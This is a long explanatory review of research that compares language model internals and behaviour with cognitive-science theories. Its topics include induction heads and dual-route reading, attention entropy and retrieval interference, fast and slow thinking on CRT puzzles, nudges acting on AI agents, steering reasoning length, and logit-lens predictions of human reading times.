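*The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd et al., 2025) reports a second kind of induction head, which copies whole words rather than one token at a time. Heads that copy single tokens can't explain how a model translates "pommes de terre" as "potatoes", since the two don't line up token by token. The paper compares the two kinds of head with a theory of how people read.

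According to this theory, people read by two parallel routes. One converts letters into sounds and works even for made-up words. The other goes straight from a whole word to its meaning. Some people with brain damage have *deep dyslexia*, in which the letter-to-sound route no longer works but the whole-word route largely does. One such patient read "canary" as "parrot" and "college" as "school".

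Feucht and colleagues looked for heads that copy whole words by using words and names that take up several tokens, such as "waxwing", which might be split into "w", "ax" and "wing". They ran a model on a text in which "waxwing" appeared twice and recorded each head's output just before the second appearance. They then patched that output into a run on a text where the word hadn't appeared. A head that copies only the next token should make "w" more likely, while one that copies the whole word should also make "ax" more likely one step later. They ranked the heads by this effect on the second token and called the top ones *concept induction heads*. They found *token induction heads* separately, by patching with random tokens and measuring the effect on the next token.

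The two rankings had little overlap. Token heads mostly attended to the token they were about to copy, while concept heads mostly attended to the last token of the word, where earlier research had found that models tend to store its meaning.

Feucht and colleagues then ablated each set of heads and gave the models lists of words to copy or transform. The results for Llama 2 7B were:

| Task | Token heads ablated | Concept heads ablated |
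|---|---|---|
| Copy random tokens | Fails | Little effect |
| Copy English words | Little effect | Little effect |
| Translate, or give synonyms or antonyms | Little effect | Accuracy falls |

Each ablation spares the task that the other damages. The model can still copy English words after either ablation because it can do so by either route.

The models' mistakes also resembled the patients'. With 32 token heads ablated, Llama 2 paraphrased a sentence instead of copying it exactly. "I have reread, not without pleasure, my comments to his lines" became "I have reread my comments on his lines". When Llama 3 had to copy a Python loop, it wrote different code that does the same thing.

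Another experiment supports the claim that concept heads carry meanings and not spellings. Feucht and colleagues patched the concept heads' outputs from a run where Llama 2 was translating "child" from Spanish to Italian into a run where it was translating a different word from Japanese to Chinese. The model wrote the Chinese word for "child". Patching a different set of heads, which represent the task, changed the output language but not the meaning.

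Token heads and concept heads are less distinct in some models. In Pythia 6.9B, ablating the token heads also damaged translation, synonyms and antonyms. Feucht and colleagues have no good explanation, but they note that Pythia had far less training text than the other models, so the two kinds of head may not have fully separated. In OLMo 2, some of the top concept heads copied single tokens earlier in training, which would fit that idea. Ablating OLMo 2's concept heads also made it worse at copying random tokens.

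The reading theory deserves more credit here than CMR does for induction heads, because it suggested what damage should do. Losing the token route should spare meaning and produce errors like "parrot" for "canary", and familiar words should survive the loss of either route. Both predictions held in Llama 2. However, researchers already knew about token heads, and the problem of translation was reason enough to look for something that copies whole words. The theory also didn't imply that concept heads would attend to the ends of words or that their output would work across languages.

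People who lose the whole-word route tend to misread irregular words like "yacht", because the usual rules give the wrong sound. This half of the human evidence has no counterpart in the models, because copying token by token always gives the right answer.

### Interference between similar words

When readers reach a verb, they have to connect it with its subject, which may be many words back. *Cue-based retrieval* theory, which Richard Lewis and others developed in the early 2000s, holds that the verb provides cues, such as "subject" and "singular", and that readers retrieve whichever earlier word matches them best. Other words that match some of the cues interfere with retrieval. *If Attention Serves as a Cognitive Model of Human Memory Retrieval* (2025) describes an experiment in which people read "was complaining" more slowly when the sentence contained another subject, "warehouse", besides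 the correct one, "resident".

This theory is over a decade older than the transformer, but it resembles attention closely, with cues in place of queries and the features of earlier words in place of keys. Ryu and Lewis (2021), in *Accounting for Agreement Phenomena in Sentence Comprehension with Transformer Language Models*, used the resemblance to derive a measure of interference from GPT-2. If several words compete, a head should spread its attention over them, which increases its entropy:

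$$H_i = -\sum_{j<i} a_{ij} \log_2 a_{ij}$$

Here $a_{ij}$ is the share of attention that the head gives to word $j$ when processing word $i$. If the head gives 90% of its attention to one noun and 10% to another when processing a verb, the entropy is 0.47 bits, compared with 1 bit if it divides its attention equally between them.

The main alternative to retrieval theories attributes reading difficulty to *surprisal*, which is $-\log_2$ of a word's probability given the words before it. Researchers can get both surprisal and an attention-based measure of retrieval from GPT-2, so they can compare the two on the same sentences.

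One test of retrieval theory uses an agreement error that people tend to overlook. "The slogan on the posters were designed" and "The slogan on the poster were designed" are both ungrammatical, but people read "were" faster after "posters", which is plural like the verb. The theory predicts this. It also predicts that in the correct sentences, people will read "was" more slowly after "poster" than after "posters", because two singular nouns compete. Experiments have found no reliable slowdown.

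*Using Transformer Language Models to Integrate Surprisal, Entropy, and Working Memory Retrieval*, a 2022 slide deck by Ryu and Lewis, reports both measures for 120 sentences from such experiments. GPT-2's surprisal, like people's reading times, differed only in the ungrammatical sentences. The entropy of a head that links verbs to their subjects differed in both grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. Retrieval theory predicts this pattern, but human data do not clearly show it. Ryu and Lewis respond that the effect in grammatical sentences is small when they measure entropy across all heads.

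GPT-2 might simply have learned the error from people who write "the posters were" when the subject is "slogan". Ryu and Lewis made a preliminary count and found such errors about twice as often when the nearby noun matched the verb as when it didn't. A doubling would explain a difference of 1 bit in surprisal, but they observed a difference of about 3 bits.

Entropy did better on relative clauses. People find "the reporter who the senator attacked" harder than "the reporter who attacked the senator", and most of the difficulty comes at the verb. GPT-2's surprisal was higher at "the", where the harder clause begins, but no higher at the verb. Entropy across all heads was higher at the verb, matching people's reading times. In a larger set of 485 sentences from stories, entropy also predicted reading times independently of surprisal, although its effect appeared one word late. Sutton reports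 that Lewis now compares attention patterns with eye movements, and that the patterns predict how long people look at particular words.

Here the researchers used the human theory to decide what to measure, but it didn't lead them to the component. Engineers designed attention for machine translation, so the models didn't learn its general resemblance to cue-based retrieval. GPT-2 did learn which cues to use and what to store about each word, whereas earlier models of retrieval relied on features that researchers had picked by hand. The evidence is correlational. In 2022, Ryu and Lewis listed as a future step changing the attention patterns directly to see whether surprisal changes too.

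### Giving models a worse memory

*When Context Misleads* (2026) describes how larger models trained on more text predict people's reading times worse than smaller ones do. One reason may be that attention has direct access to the whole context, which people lack. If so, limiting a model's memory in a human-like way should improve its predictions.

*Linear Recency Bias During Training Improves Transformers' Fit to Reading Times* (2025) found that transformers fit human reading times better when trained with a bias that lowers attention scores for more distant words. The rate of decay differed between heads, which may have helped the model track different kinds of grammatical relation. *A Language Model with Limited Memory Capacity Captures Interference* (2023) used a model with a single attention head, which reproduced interference from words with similar meanings or grammatical roles. *What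 Transformer Attention Mechanism Provides the Best Fit for Human Reading Times?* compared seven modified forms of attention and found that limits based on interference between similar words improved the fit more than limits based on distance.

But *Human-like fleeting memory improves language learning but impairs reading time prediction* reports the opposite result. Its models learned language better with fleeting memory, including on tests of grammar, but their surprisal predicted reading times worse. The usual explanations for why better language models predict reading times worse could not account for this. Both this study and the one on recency bias made distant words less available, so the effect of a fading memory seems to depend on details that nobody has yet identified.

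## Fast and slow thinking as a description of language models

A bat and a ball cost 110 cents together, and the bat costs 100 cents more than the ball. How much does the ball cost? Many people immediately think of 10 cents, but then the bat would cost 110 cents and the pair 120. If the ball costs $x$ cents, then $x + (x + 100) = 110$, so the ball costs 5 cents.

Dual-process theorists usually explain the error by saying that fast, automatic thinking, often called System 1, produces "10 cents". Slow, effortful thinking, or System 2, could work out the right answer, but people avoid effort, so many stop at their first thought. AI researchers have borrowed these terms for language models. But psychologists disagree about much of the theory, and their disagreements affect what an interpretability researcher should look for.

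### Disputes about the theory in people

In the most common version of the theory, people think fast by default and switch to slow thinking when the fast answer is wrong. De Neys (2023) objects in *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking* that this is circular, because people could notice that the fast answer, "10 cents", conflicts with the right one only if slow thinking were already running. Other theorists hold that both processes start together. That avoids the circularity, but people would spend effort on every easy question. The fast process would also have to wait for the slow one before their answers could be compared, so it would no longer be fast.

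De Neys traces both problems to the assumption that fast thinking can't produce the right answer. In some experiments, people answer at once, under time pressure or while holding something else in memory, and then answer again with no time limit. Those who end up with "5 cents" usually said it the first time. People who say "10 cents" also tend to answer more slowly and less confidently than they do on a version without the trap, which suggests that they register the conflict. In one of the largest studies of such tasks, restricting deliberation only reduced accuracy from 62% to 52%.

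De Neys concedes that nobody can say how many seconds of thought count as deliberation, so someone defending the view that only slow thinking can reach certain answers can always claim that some deliberation occurred. Low, Butterfill and Michael (2023) argue in *A view from mindreading on fast-and-slow thinking* that research on how people track each other's mental states provides abundant evidence for such answers.

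Single-process theorists hold that intuition and deliberation differ only in degree. An experiment in *Thinking fast, slow, and everywhere in between in humans and language models* fits this view. People learned how neighbouring variables in a simple causal model were related, then made predictions about every pair, some with a five-second limit. Time pressure and the distance between the variables both affected the predictions, but the effect of one hardly depended on the other. People seemed to reason step by step with or without the limit, and to accept more errors per step when rushed. If people generally speed up this way, they may have a single process that can trade accuracy for speed rather than a separate fast component.

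### Intuitive errors from GPT-3 to ChatGPT

The bat-and-ball problem belongs to the Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT), whose questions all have a tempting wrong answer. For *Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models*, Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2023) gave OpenAI's models new questions of this type. *Just Like Your Brain, ChatGPT Solves Problems Better When It Slows Down* (Reese, 2023) describes one of them. If the lilies on a lake double every day and cover it in 10 days, how many days do they take to cover half of it? The tempting answer is 5, but the correct answer is 9.

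Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Code Owns the Simulation, Jev Owns the Evaluation*, list the results for people and three of the models:

| | Correct | Tempting answer |
|---|---|---|
| People | 38% | 55% |
| GPT-3 (davinci-003) | 5% | 80% |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 59% | 15% |
| ChatGPT-4 | 96% | 0% |

The tempting errors became more common as models grew and then mostly disappeared with ChatGPT. The increase was partly a sign of ability, since a model has to understand a question to be misled by it. According to Reese, GPT-1 and GPT-2 hardly understood the questions.

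GPT-3 did better when it wrote a *chain of thought*, the text a model produces while working towards an answer. When the researchers added "Let's use algebra to solve this problem", its accuracy rose to about 30% and its tempting wrong answers fell to about 25%. ChatGPT usually wrote out its reasoning without being asked, but it remained accurate when the researchers prevented this. Their preprint, *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models* (2022), suggests that ChatGPT's training data probably included enough similar puzzles for it to answer them intuitively. A person who has practised such puzzles may also be able to answer them without deliberating.

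### Content effects and newer models

People often call a valid argument invalid when its conclusion is absurd, as in "All mammals can walk, and whales are mammals, so whales can walk." A *content effect* is a change in judgements of validity caused by how believable an argument's content is. According to *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025), Lampinen and colleagues showed in 2024 that language models have content effects too, both in arguments of this form and in the Wason selection task, where one chooses which cards to turn over to test a rule. Other researchers have since found content effects in other types of inference.

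The effect is now very small in some models but not in others. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) compared 14 models on arguments whose logic agreed or clashed with intuition. Accuracy was on average 10.8 percentage points lower when logic and intuition clashed. For Llama 3.2 3B, it fell from 82.0% to 35.2%, and for Gemini 2.5 Pro only from 100% to 98.6%.

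Writing out the reasoning doesn't reliably remove the effect. In the same study, accuracy fell from 86.3% to 58.3% for Qwen3-Next Thinking, a *reasoning model*, meaning one trained to write a chain of thought before it answers. *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that in their chains of thought, models often just justified the believable conclusion, despite a prompt to ignore plausibility. If slow thinking is supposed to correct fast thinking, these chains of thought don't count as slow thinking, even though they are long.

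Other biases have also declined unevenly. *Cross-linguistic patterns of cognitive biases in large language models* tested ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini in three languages. The models beat the human control group on the Wason task in all but one condition, but they still showed signs of the availability heuristic, the tendency to judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind.

### Nudges and AI agents

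A nudge makes people more likely to choose one option by changing how the options are presented, without forbidding the others. A preselected default is a common example. Dual-process theorists classify defaults as automatic nudges because they work without much thought, and classify some other nudges, including appeals to what other people do, as reflective.

In *AI agents are sensitive to nudges*, Cherep, Maes and Singh (2026) had 14 models play a game in which they paid to reveal hidden prizes and then chose a basket. People chose a certain basket 51% of the time when it wasn't the default and 88% when it was. Several models, including GPT-4o and o3 Mini, accepted the default every time. At their usual settings, stronger reasoning models such as GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet did not differ significantly from people. GPT-5 accepted the default 99% of the time at minimum reasoning effort,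 but at medium effort it accepted the default less often than people did.

Most of this would not have shown up in the game's scores. When there was a default, people averaged 175 points and nearly all the models earned between 175 and 179, because the default was usually a decent choice.

Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2026) found in *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* that high reasoning weakened the effect of default nudges on agents but strengthened the effect of social-influence nudges. They sent 3,600 agents into a simulated online grocery store. The agents ran on six models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with reasoning either off or set to high.

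Halimeh and colleagues see this as the pattern dual-process theory predicts, but stress that they compare only behaviour. A simpler explanation for the social nudge's stronger effect is that a model that writes more has more opportunity to mention other shoppers' choices and count them as evidence. Also, defaults lost their effect mainly in the larger model from each company, while social influence grew mainly in the smaller one. This makes it less likely that high reasoning switches on the same second process in all six models.

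### Three mappings onto a network

Researchers who describe language models as fast and slow thinkers can mean any of three things, and each makes its own predictions about a model's internals:

| Mapping | What it predicts | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| One forward pass is fast, and a chain of thought is slow | Before the model writes anything, its activations favour the tempting answer. Changing the written steps changes the final answer. | The model can already give the right answer without writing, or the written steps make no difference. |
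| Using knowledge stored in the weights is automatic, and using the prompt is controlled | The two rely on different pathways, and ablating one largely spares the other. | The same parts do both jobs, so no ablation separates them. |
| Early layers are fast, and late layers are slow | The tempting answer leads in early layers, and later layers overturn it. | The right answer leads as soon as any answer is readable, or ablating the later layers doesn't bring the tempting answer back. |

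The first mapping places slow thinking outside a single forward pass, while the other two place both fast and slow thinking inside it, so evidence for one mapping is not evidence for the others.

**Forward passes and chains of thought.** Sources disagree about whether language models resemble System 1 or System 2. In Reese's article, Kosinski says that models without written reasoning can only intuit the next word. Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*, calls language models System 2 machines because they generate text one token at a time. Both descriptions are reasonable, since a chain of thought is a long series of forward passes.

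Yang and colleagues' results are evidence against the simple version of the mapping. They tested Jev, a model that assigns a probability to each option in a list in a single call, without writing any reasoning. It chose the right answer to 99% of the CRT questions and the tempting one to 1%. It also got 96% right on control questions where the intuitive answer was correct, so it wasn't just avoiding answers that look intuitive. Jev had an easier task than the people in the original study, because it could check four listed answers while they had to produce their own. Still, a tempting answer evidently isn't enough to make a model answer wrongly in a single call.

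Jev did much worse when it had to predict something and then use the prediction. In one game, it chose between rows of payoffs while an opponent chose the column. Row C had the highest average payoff, but the opponent had an obvious best column, and in that column row B paid 83 and row C paid 62. Jev gave C a probability of 79% and B 13%. When the prompt named the opponent's column, the probability of B rose to 96%. Across all such games, Jev chose the best row about a third of the time. When asked separately, it predicted the opponent's move correctly 90% of the time, but it chose no better in the games where its prediction was right. When the researchers included Jev's prediction in a second call, it chose the best row 94% of the time.

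This suggests a better version of the mapping, in which writing helps because it turns an intermediate result into an input. A single forward pass can still sometimes combine two steps, as Claude 3.5 Haiku apparently did in going from Dallas to Texas to Austin. How much a model writes, and whether that correlates with how long people take, are separate questions.

**Weights and prompts.** In his interview with Carroll, Mindscape's *Chandra Sripada on How LLMs and Humans Are Cognitive Cousins* (2026), Sripada favours treating completion from a model's weights as fast thinking and inference from the prompt as slow thinking. A model can complete "Michael Jordan plays" from its weights. To complete "Albert Einstein is German, Mahatma Gandhi is Indian, Marie Curie is", it has to infer from the prompt that the next word should be a nationality. Sripada also counts chains of thought as slow thinking,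 so his account combines the first two mappings.

Sripada's lab tested the idea on a small model, Gemma 2B, with a version of the Stroop task. The prompt gave a rule that swaps red and blue, followed by "The crayon is red, so you say the crayon is". Sripada describes finding causal pathways for the habitual answer, "red", and others that oppose it by applying the rule. Fine-tuning the model to strengthen the habit had the effects the theory predicts. Making the rule very long made the model use the prompt less, and hurt performance only when the rule and the habit conflicted, as it would in people.

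The interview gives no effect sizes, but its evidence is the right kind because it concerns pathways as well as behaviour. I would not describe the habitual answer as knowledge stored in the weights.

The model copies "red" from a few words earlier, much as an induction head does, so the experiment sets a well-practised use of the prompt against an unfamiliar one. Sripada accepts that the distinction is one of degree, since everything a model does requires both weights and activations.

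*A Unified Theory of Dual-Process Control* (2022) suggests a more precise test. It models the Stroop task with two connected networks. One represents the instruction, while the other does not use it and favours the response that was most frequent in training. If a language model has a comparable division, the pathways that produce "red" should carry little information about the swapping rule, which a probe could check.

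Behavioural results on conflict tasks are mixed. In *Conflict Adaptation in Vision-Language Models* (2025), 12 of 13 models gave the right answer a higher probability when one conflict followed another, as people do. But on the Stroop task in *CogBattery*, models answered with the word in 37.6% of conflicts, compared with 4.2% for people. Dolan (2026), in *Advanced AI models suffer a near-total collapse on classic psychology test*, describes a study in which models lost the ability to override the automatic response as the task became more demanding. Models may have both kinds of pathway but control the habitual response much less well than people do.

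Feiman (2023) points out in *Conflict Paradigms Cannot Reveal Competence* that measuring how one process interferes with another in any conflict task reveals little about how the second works on its own. Interpretability researchers can get around this in a way psychologists can't, by ablating the habitual pathways and testing the others alone. According to Sutton, Sripada also plans to scan people's brains during conflict tasks and compare the patterns with the model's.

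One mapping matches early layers to fast thinking and late layers to slow thinking, treating depth in the network as time. *Signatures of human-like processing* (2025) relies on this mapping in its search for Chicago. The experiment on causal reasoning under time pressure similarly used readouts from early layers to model people who have to answer quickly.

### Steering the speed of thinking

In *Controlling Thinking Speed in Reasoning Models*, Lin, Fu and colleagues (2025) looked for a direction in activation space that controls how fast a reasoning model thinks. They first noticed that one model's shortest answers to maths problems tended to start with "To" or "First", and its longest with "Okay" or "Alright". The 100 shortest averaged about 260 tokens and the 100 longest about 24,000. Forcing two models to start with "To" shortened their answers by factors of 5.4 and 3.3, and the models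 kept 60% and 68% of their original accuracy.

To find the direction, the researchers collected a short and a long answer to each of many maths problems and kept the opening of each. They recorded the activations at the last token of both openings and subtracted one set from the other. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which data vary most. The analysis subtracts the average first, which would have removed any direction that all the differences shared, so they reversed half of the differences beforehand. They added the resulting vector $v$ at chosen layers while the model wrote each token:

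$$h_\ell \leftarrow h_\ell + \alpha v_\ell$$

A positive $\alpha$ made the reasoning shorter and more direct. A negative one made it longer, with more checking and backtracking. The researchers tested four models with 7 to 32 billion parameters on maths, science and coding problems:

| Steering strength $\alpha$ | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|
| 4, 8, 12, 16 (faster) | 8.2, 10.7, 11.2 and 11.4 points above the same models cut off at a similar length |
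| −2, −4, −6 (slower) | 0.5, 1.5 and 1.2 points above the unsteered models |

The first row compares faster reasoning with normal reasoning that was stopped early, so it doesn't show that faster reasoning beats normal reasoning allowed to finish. The gains from slowing down were small and did not grow steadily. Lin and colleagues also varied the speed within a single answer, slowing the model down where early and late layers disagreed most about the next token. This raised accuracy by 1.3% on average with 8.6% fewer tokens.

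The vector came only from maths problems but also worked on science and code, so it isn't specific to one subject. It may still represent a style of writing more than a way of thinking. It also doesn't distinguish a single forward pass from a chain of thought, because even the "fast" answers are chains of thought.

Lin and colleagues describe two modes with a switch between them, but their steering results fit one adjustable quantity better. As $\alpha$ changed, individual steps gradually became terser or more careful, though the opening words look more like a switch. Plotting the lengths of many answers at an intermediate $\alpha$ could settle the question. Two modes should produce a cluster of short answers and a cluster of long ones, while a single quantity should produce one cluster in between.

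Average accuracy can't show whether a model switches between two styles of reasoning or blends them. In *Reasoning on a Spectrum*, Ziabari, Ghazizadeh and colleagues (2025) trained models on intuitive answers, analytical answers or mixtures of the two, all of about the same length. The analytical models did better at arithmetic and the intuitive ones at common-sense questions, and accuracy changed steadily with the mixture. But if one style scores 60% and the other 80%, a model that uses each half the time will average 70%, and a model with a blended style might too.

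### Imitation without a shared cause

Language models learn from human text, so a human-like error may come from imitation rather than a shared cause. The researcher Jake Russin makes this point in The Brown Daily Herald's *LLM reasoning has striking similarities with human cognition, Brown researchers find* (2026). Frongia, Salis and Lieto (2026) likewise argue that human-level performance is not evidence of human-like computation.

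Imitation doesn't explain the CRT results very well. A model that copied people's answers should make the tempting error about as often as they do, but GPT-3 made it 80% of the time and people made it 55% of the time. GPT-3 may instead have learned a shortcut that usually works. In many simple word problems, subtracting one number from the other gives the right answer, and people could pick up the same habit from the same kind of problem. The error would then have the same cause in both, even if the model had never read a person's wrong answer.

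On other tasks, language models make fewer human-like errors. *(Ir)rationality and cognitive biases in large language models* found that most of the models' wrong answers did not come from the bias that each task was designed to reveal. GPT-3.5 showed the most human-like biases, but in only 21.7% of its responses. Errors that people don't make are evidence against both imitation and a shared cause.

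Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2026) question the contrast in *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*. They propose that people also act by completing patterns learned from their culture, applying explicit rules in context and well-practised ones from long-term memory. If they are right, imitation is also part of what causes human behaviour, but the theory doesn't show that language models complete patterns in the same way people do.

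Experiments that manipulate the supposed cause are more informative than error rates. Sripada's long rule is one example, though a long rule might hamper any system with limited capacity. Another approach is to train a model without human text. The two-network model of the Stroop task learned only from the task itself and still reproduced the human pattern of interference, which shows that interference can arise without imitation. Its designers built in the division between the networks, so the result can't show that prediction alone produces such a division. Content effects are harder to test this way because a language model learns which conclusions are believable from the same text that contains people's mistakes, so researchers have to look at the attention heads that process the argument.

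## Competing answers within a single forward pass

Hu and colleagues looked for an early lead for Chicago over Springfield in 18 language models, from GPT-2 with 124 million parameters to Llama 3.1 with 405 billion. They also tested two small vision models.

### Reading an answer from every layer

The *logit lens*, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, applies the model's last step to the residual stream at an earlier layer $\ell$:

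$$p_\ell = \mathrm{softmax}\bigl(\mathrm{LayerNorm}(h_\ell)\, W_U\bigr)$$

LayerNorm rescales the activations, the matrix $W_U$ gives every token in the vocabulary a score called a logit, and the softmax turns these scores into probabilities. The result is the prediction the model would make if the later layers added nothing.

This works well only if early layers encode words in roughly the same way as the last layer, and they may not. The *tuned lens* (Belrose and colleagues, 2023) therefore replaces $h_\ell$ with $h_\ell W_\ell + b_\ell$ before the last step. Researchers keep the model fixed and train $W_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ separately for each layer to bring the readout as close as possible to the model's final prediction.

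Hu and colleagues mostly used the logit lens. They gave the models prompts like "The capital of Illinois is" and computed the log-odds of the correct answer over the intuitive one at each layer:

$$\Delta_\ell = \log p_\ell(\text{correct}) - \log p_\ell(\text{intuitive})$$

A value of 0 means the two answers are equally probable, and a value of −2 means Chicago is about seven times as probable as Springfield. The measure uses only the first token of each answer, so if a model splits "Springfield" into "Spring" and "field", the measure compares "Spring" with "Chicago".

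Here are invented log-odds for a model with five layers:

| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois: Springfield over Chicago | 0.3 | −2.0 | −1.0 | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| France: Paris over Marseille | 0.5 | 1.2 | 2.0 | 3.5 | 5.0 |

The *change of mind* score measures the size of the reversal. For Illinois, the log-odds rise from −2.0 to 3.0, a change of 5, and Springfield ends up about 20 times as probable as Chicago. France shows no reversal because Paris leads throughout.

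The *time to decision* is the layer from which the correct answer stays ahead:

$$\mathrm{TTD} = \min\{\ell : \Delta_k > 0 \text{ for every } k \ge \ell\}$$

This is 4 for Illinois and 1 for France. Springfield's slight lead at layer 1 doesn't count, because Chicago then overtakes it.

### Items with and without a tempting answer

Five of the six domains use text. Items in these domains look like this:

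| Domain | Prompt | Correct | Tempting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalling capitals | "The capital of Illinois is" | Springfield | Chicago |
| Recognising capitals | The same, after a sentence that names both cities | Springfield | Chicago |
| Animals | "A whale is a type of" | mammal | fish |
| Gender bias | "The carpenter is somebody's grandmother. The carpenter is a" | woman | man |
| Syllogisms | An argument, then "The argument is" | valid or invalid, by logic | valid or invalid, by believability |

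For comparison, each domain also has items where the obvious answer is right, such as classifying a salmon as a fish. In the sixth domain, vision models name objects in distorted photographs. This domain has no paired wrong answers, so it can't show this kind of conflict.

Both scores were generally higher when there was a tempting wrong answer, though the change-of-mind scores for gender bias and syllogisms showed no such difference. The pattern was strongest in mid-sized models. Hagendorff and colleagues similarly found that tempting errors in OpenAI's models increased and then decreased as model size grew.

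### Predicting where people hesitate

In the second experiment, the researchers tested whether the layers predict how people behave on the same items. In the recall task, 56 people typed the capitals of 42 countries and US states. The researchers recorded accuracy, response time, backspaces, the number of keypresses relative to answer length, and how long people waited before typing their final answer. Another 41 people chose between two cities by pressing a key.

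The other human data came from earlier studies. In the animal study, 108 people classified animals by moving a computer mouse towards one of two categories. A path that bends towards "fish" before ending at "mammal" suggests that the person was partly drawn to the wrong answer. The syllogism data covered 192 arguments, half of which used nonsense words in place of meaningful ones. There were no human data for gender bias.

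People's response times might simply follow how sure the model is at the end. Hu and colleagues therefore started with a baseline regression on four properties of the model's final output, and all the interactions between them:

- how spread out the probabilities are
- the rank of the correct answer
- its log probability
- its log-odds over the tempting answer

They then added one measure of the layers at a time, such as the time to decision, or the sum of the uncertainty over all layers. To decide whether the addition helped, they used the Bayes factor:

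$$\mathrm{BF} = \frac{P(\text{human data} \mid \text{baseline plus the new measure})}{P(\text{human data} \mid \text{baseline})}$$

A Bayes factor of 3 means that the human data are three times as probable under the larger regression as under the smaller one. The Bayes factor penalises flexibility, so it doesn't automatically favour the larger regression when the extra measure slightly improves the fit.

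Many of the added measures improved the predictions for both text and vision, but many combinations of model, measure and human behaviour showed almost no relation. For text, measures of the model's confidence in the right answer tended to predict people's accuracy better than their effort, while measures of its uncertainty did the reverse. The vision results didn't follow this pattern.

Larger models did not consistently predict people's behaviour better. They explained more of the variation in the capital-recognition and syllogism tasks, but less in the animal task. For recalling capitals, the gains from size levelled off.

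The design makes the Bayes factors hard to take at face value. There were only 19 animals and 42 places, while the baseline had up to 15 terms. Except for syllogisms, the regressions also allowed for differences between participants but not between items. They therefore treated each person's hesitation over Illinois as separate evidence about the same number from the model, which probably makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

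It's also unclear whether the *sequence* of layers is what matters. The results held up with a baseline taken from the middle layer instead of the last one, but the middle layer isn't necessarily the best single layer, and studies of reading suggest that the choice of layer makes a big difference.

### Early layers and fast reading

Kuribayashi, Oseki and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally*, computed surprisal from every layer of 21 language models, with 14 million to 66 billion parameters, and compared it with people's responses to the same words. They used four measures:

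- **Self-paced reading:** how long people take to press a button for the next word.
- **First-pass gaze:** how long people look at a word before their eyes first leave it, typically about 200 milliseconds.
- **Maze:** how long people take to choose which of two words continues the sentence.
- **N400:** the brain response to odd words like "socks" in the sentence about warm bread, which peaks about 400 milliseconds after the word.

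Their regressions already included the length and frequency of the current word and the two before it, and the surprisal of the earlier two. The table shows how much adding the current word's surprisal improved the fit, averaged over models. Each cell lists the figure for the first fifth of the layers, then the last fifth.

| Text | Human measure | Logit lens | Tuned lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Stories | Self-paced reading | 23.6, 7.1 | 16.9, 6.3 |
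| Natural Stories | Maze | 1.6, 31.8 | 9.7, 39.6 |
| UCL corpus | First-pass gaze | 22.6, 5.0 | 16.3, 5.6 |
| UCL corpus | N400 | 57.5, 32.3 | 11.3, 37.1 |

Both Natural Stories rows use the same text, yet early layers predict how long people take to read a word and late layers predict how long they take to choose it. Across all the datasets, the layers that best predicted the N400 and maze measures were significantly later than those that best predicted first-pass gaze.

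In the N400 row, the results favour early layers with the logit lens and late layers with the tuned lens. Part of this difference could come from the models rather than the lens, since only 14 of the 21 models had a tuned lens available.

Larger models had been found to predict reading times worse than smaller ones, but with each model's best layer in place of its last, larger models generally did as well or better. A model with more layers has more chances to produce a good one by luck, the same problem that Gröger and colleagues found when comparing text and image models. Luck can't be the whole explanation, though, because in most of the larger models, roughly 80% of the internal layers, read with the logit lens, predicted reading times better than any last layer in the same family.

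The link between depth and speed is less general than it appears in the table. The researchers couldn't confirm it with other measures, including second-pass gaze and a later brain response called the P600. In a test on 13 languages, the best layers tended to be later than in English.

Another good explanation doesn't involve time. Kuribayashi and colleagues found that early layers' surprisal resembles that of a bigram model, which predicts each word from only the one before it. Later layers use more of the context. Choosing a continuation in the maze task probably requires more context than moving one's eyes along a line, so depth may correspond to how much context people use rather than when they use it. The two are hard to separate because they are often correlated in people.

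More recent work supports the early half of the pattern better than the late half. *Probing for Reading Times* (Tsipidi, Kiegeland and colleagues, 2026) predicted reading times from the activations themselves. Early layers did better than surprisal on first fixations and gaze durations, but surprisal did better on total reading time. The best predictor varied a lot between languages. *Scaling and context steer LLMs along the same computational path* (Raugel, Rapin and colleagues, 2025) compared 17 models with brain signals recorded over time as people listened to ten hours of an audiobook. The paper concludes that scale and context bring a model's sequence of computations closer to the brain's.

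### Word frequency and the choice of lens

If early layers behave like a bigram model, "Chicago" may lead early mainly because it is a much more common word than "Springfield". A layer that has barely used the prompt might favour it after almost any sentence about American cities. For France, the right answer, "Paris", is also the more common word. Comparing the two kinds of item would then show a difference in word frequency, not a conflict between a quick answer and a considered one.

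In Hu and colleagues' results, the change-of-mind score didn't rise in two domains, gender bias and syllogisms, which fits the frequency explanation. The answers are always "woman" and "man" in the first and "valid" and "invalid" in the second, so neither word is consistently the tempting one. But frequency wouldn't explain a later time to decision in those domains.

*Wrong Before Right* (Deng, 2026) mostly removes this problem by taking two prompts that call for opposite answers and subtracting the log-odds for one from the log-odds for the other. For capitals, the second prompt could be "The largest city in Illinois is". Suppose the log-odds of Springfield over Chicago at layer 2 are −2.0 for the capital prompt and −2.2 for the largest-city prompt. Chicago leads on both prompts, but the difference of +0.2 means that asking for the capital already shifts the log-odds slightly toward Springfield.

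Deng applied this to 278 pairs of prompts that differ in something like a negation, using models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Even after the subtraction, the middle layers often favored the wrong answer. At least on these prompts, early preferences for wrong answers therefore can't always be explained by word frequency alone.

However, the logit lens badly exaggerated them in one model family. Deng also transplanted activations from the middle layers into a neutral prompt to see which answer they would make the model produce. For Llama 3, the wrong preference measured 0.72 with the lens and 0.023 with the transplant. That thirtyfold gap is hard to dismiss, although a transplant can understate the preference because some information may only be usable in its original context. Six of the 18 language models that Hu and colleagues tested are Llama models.

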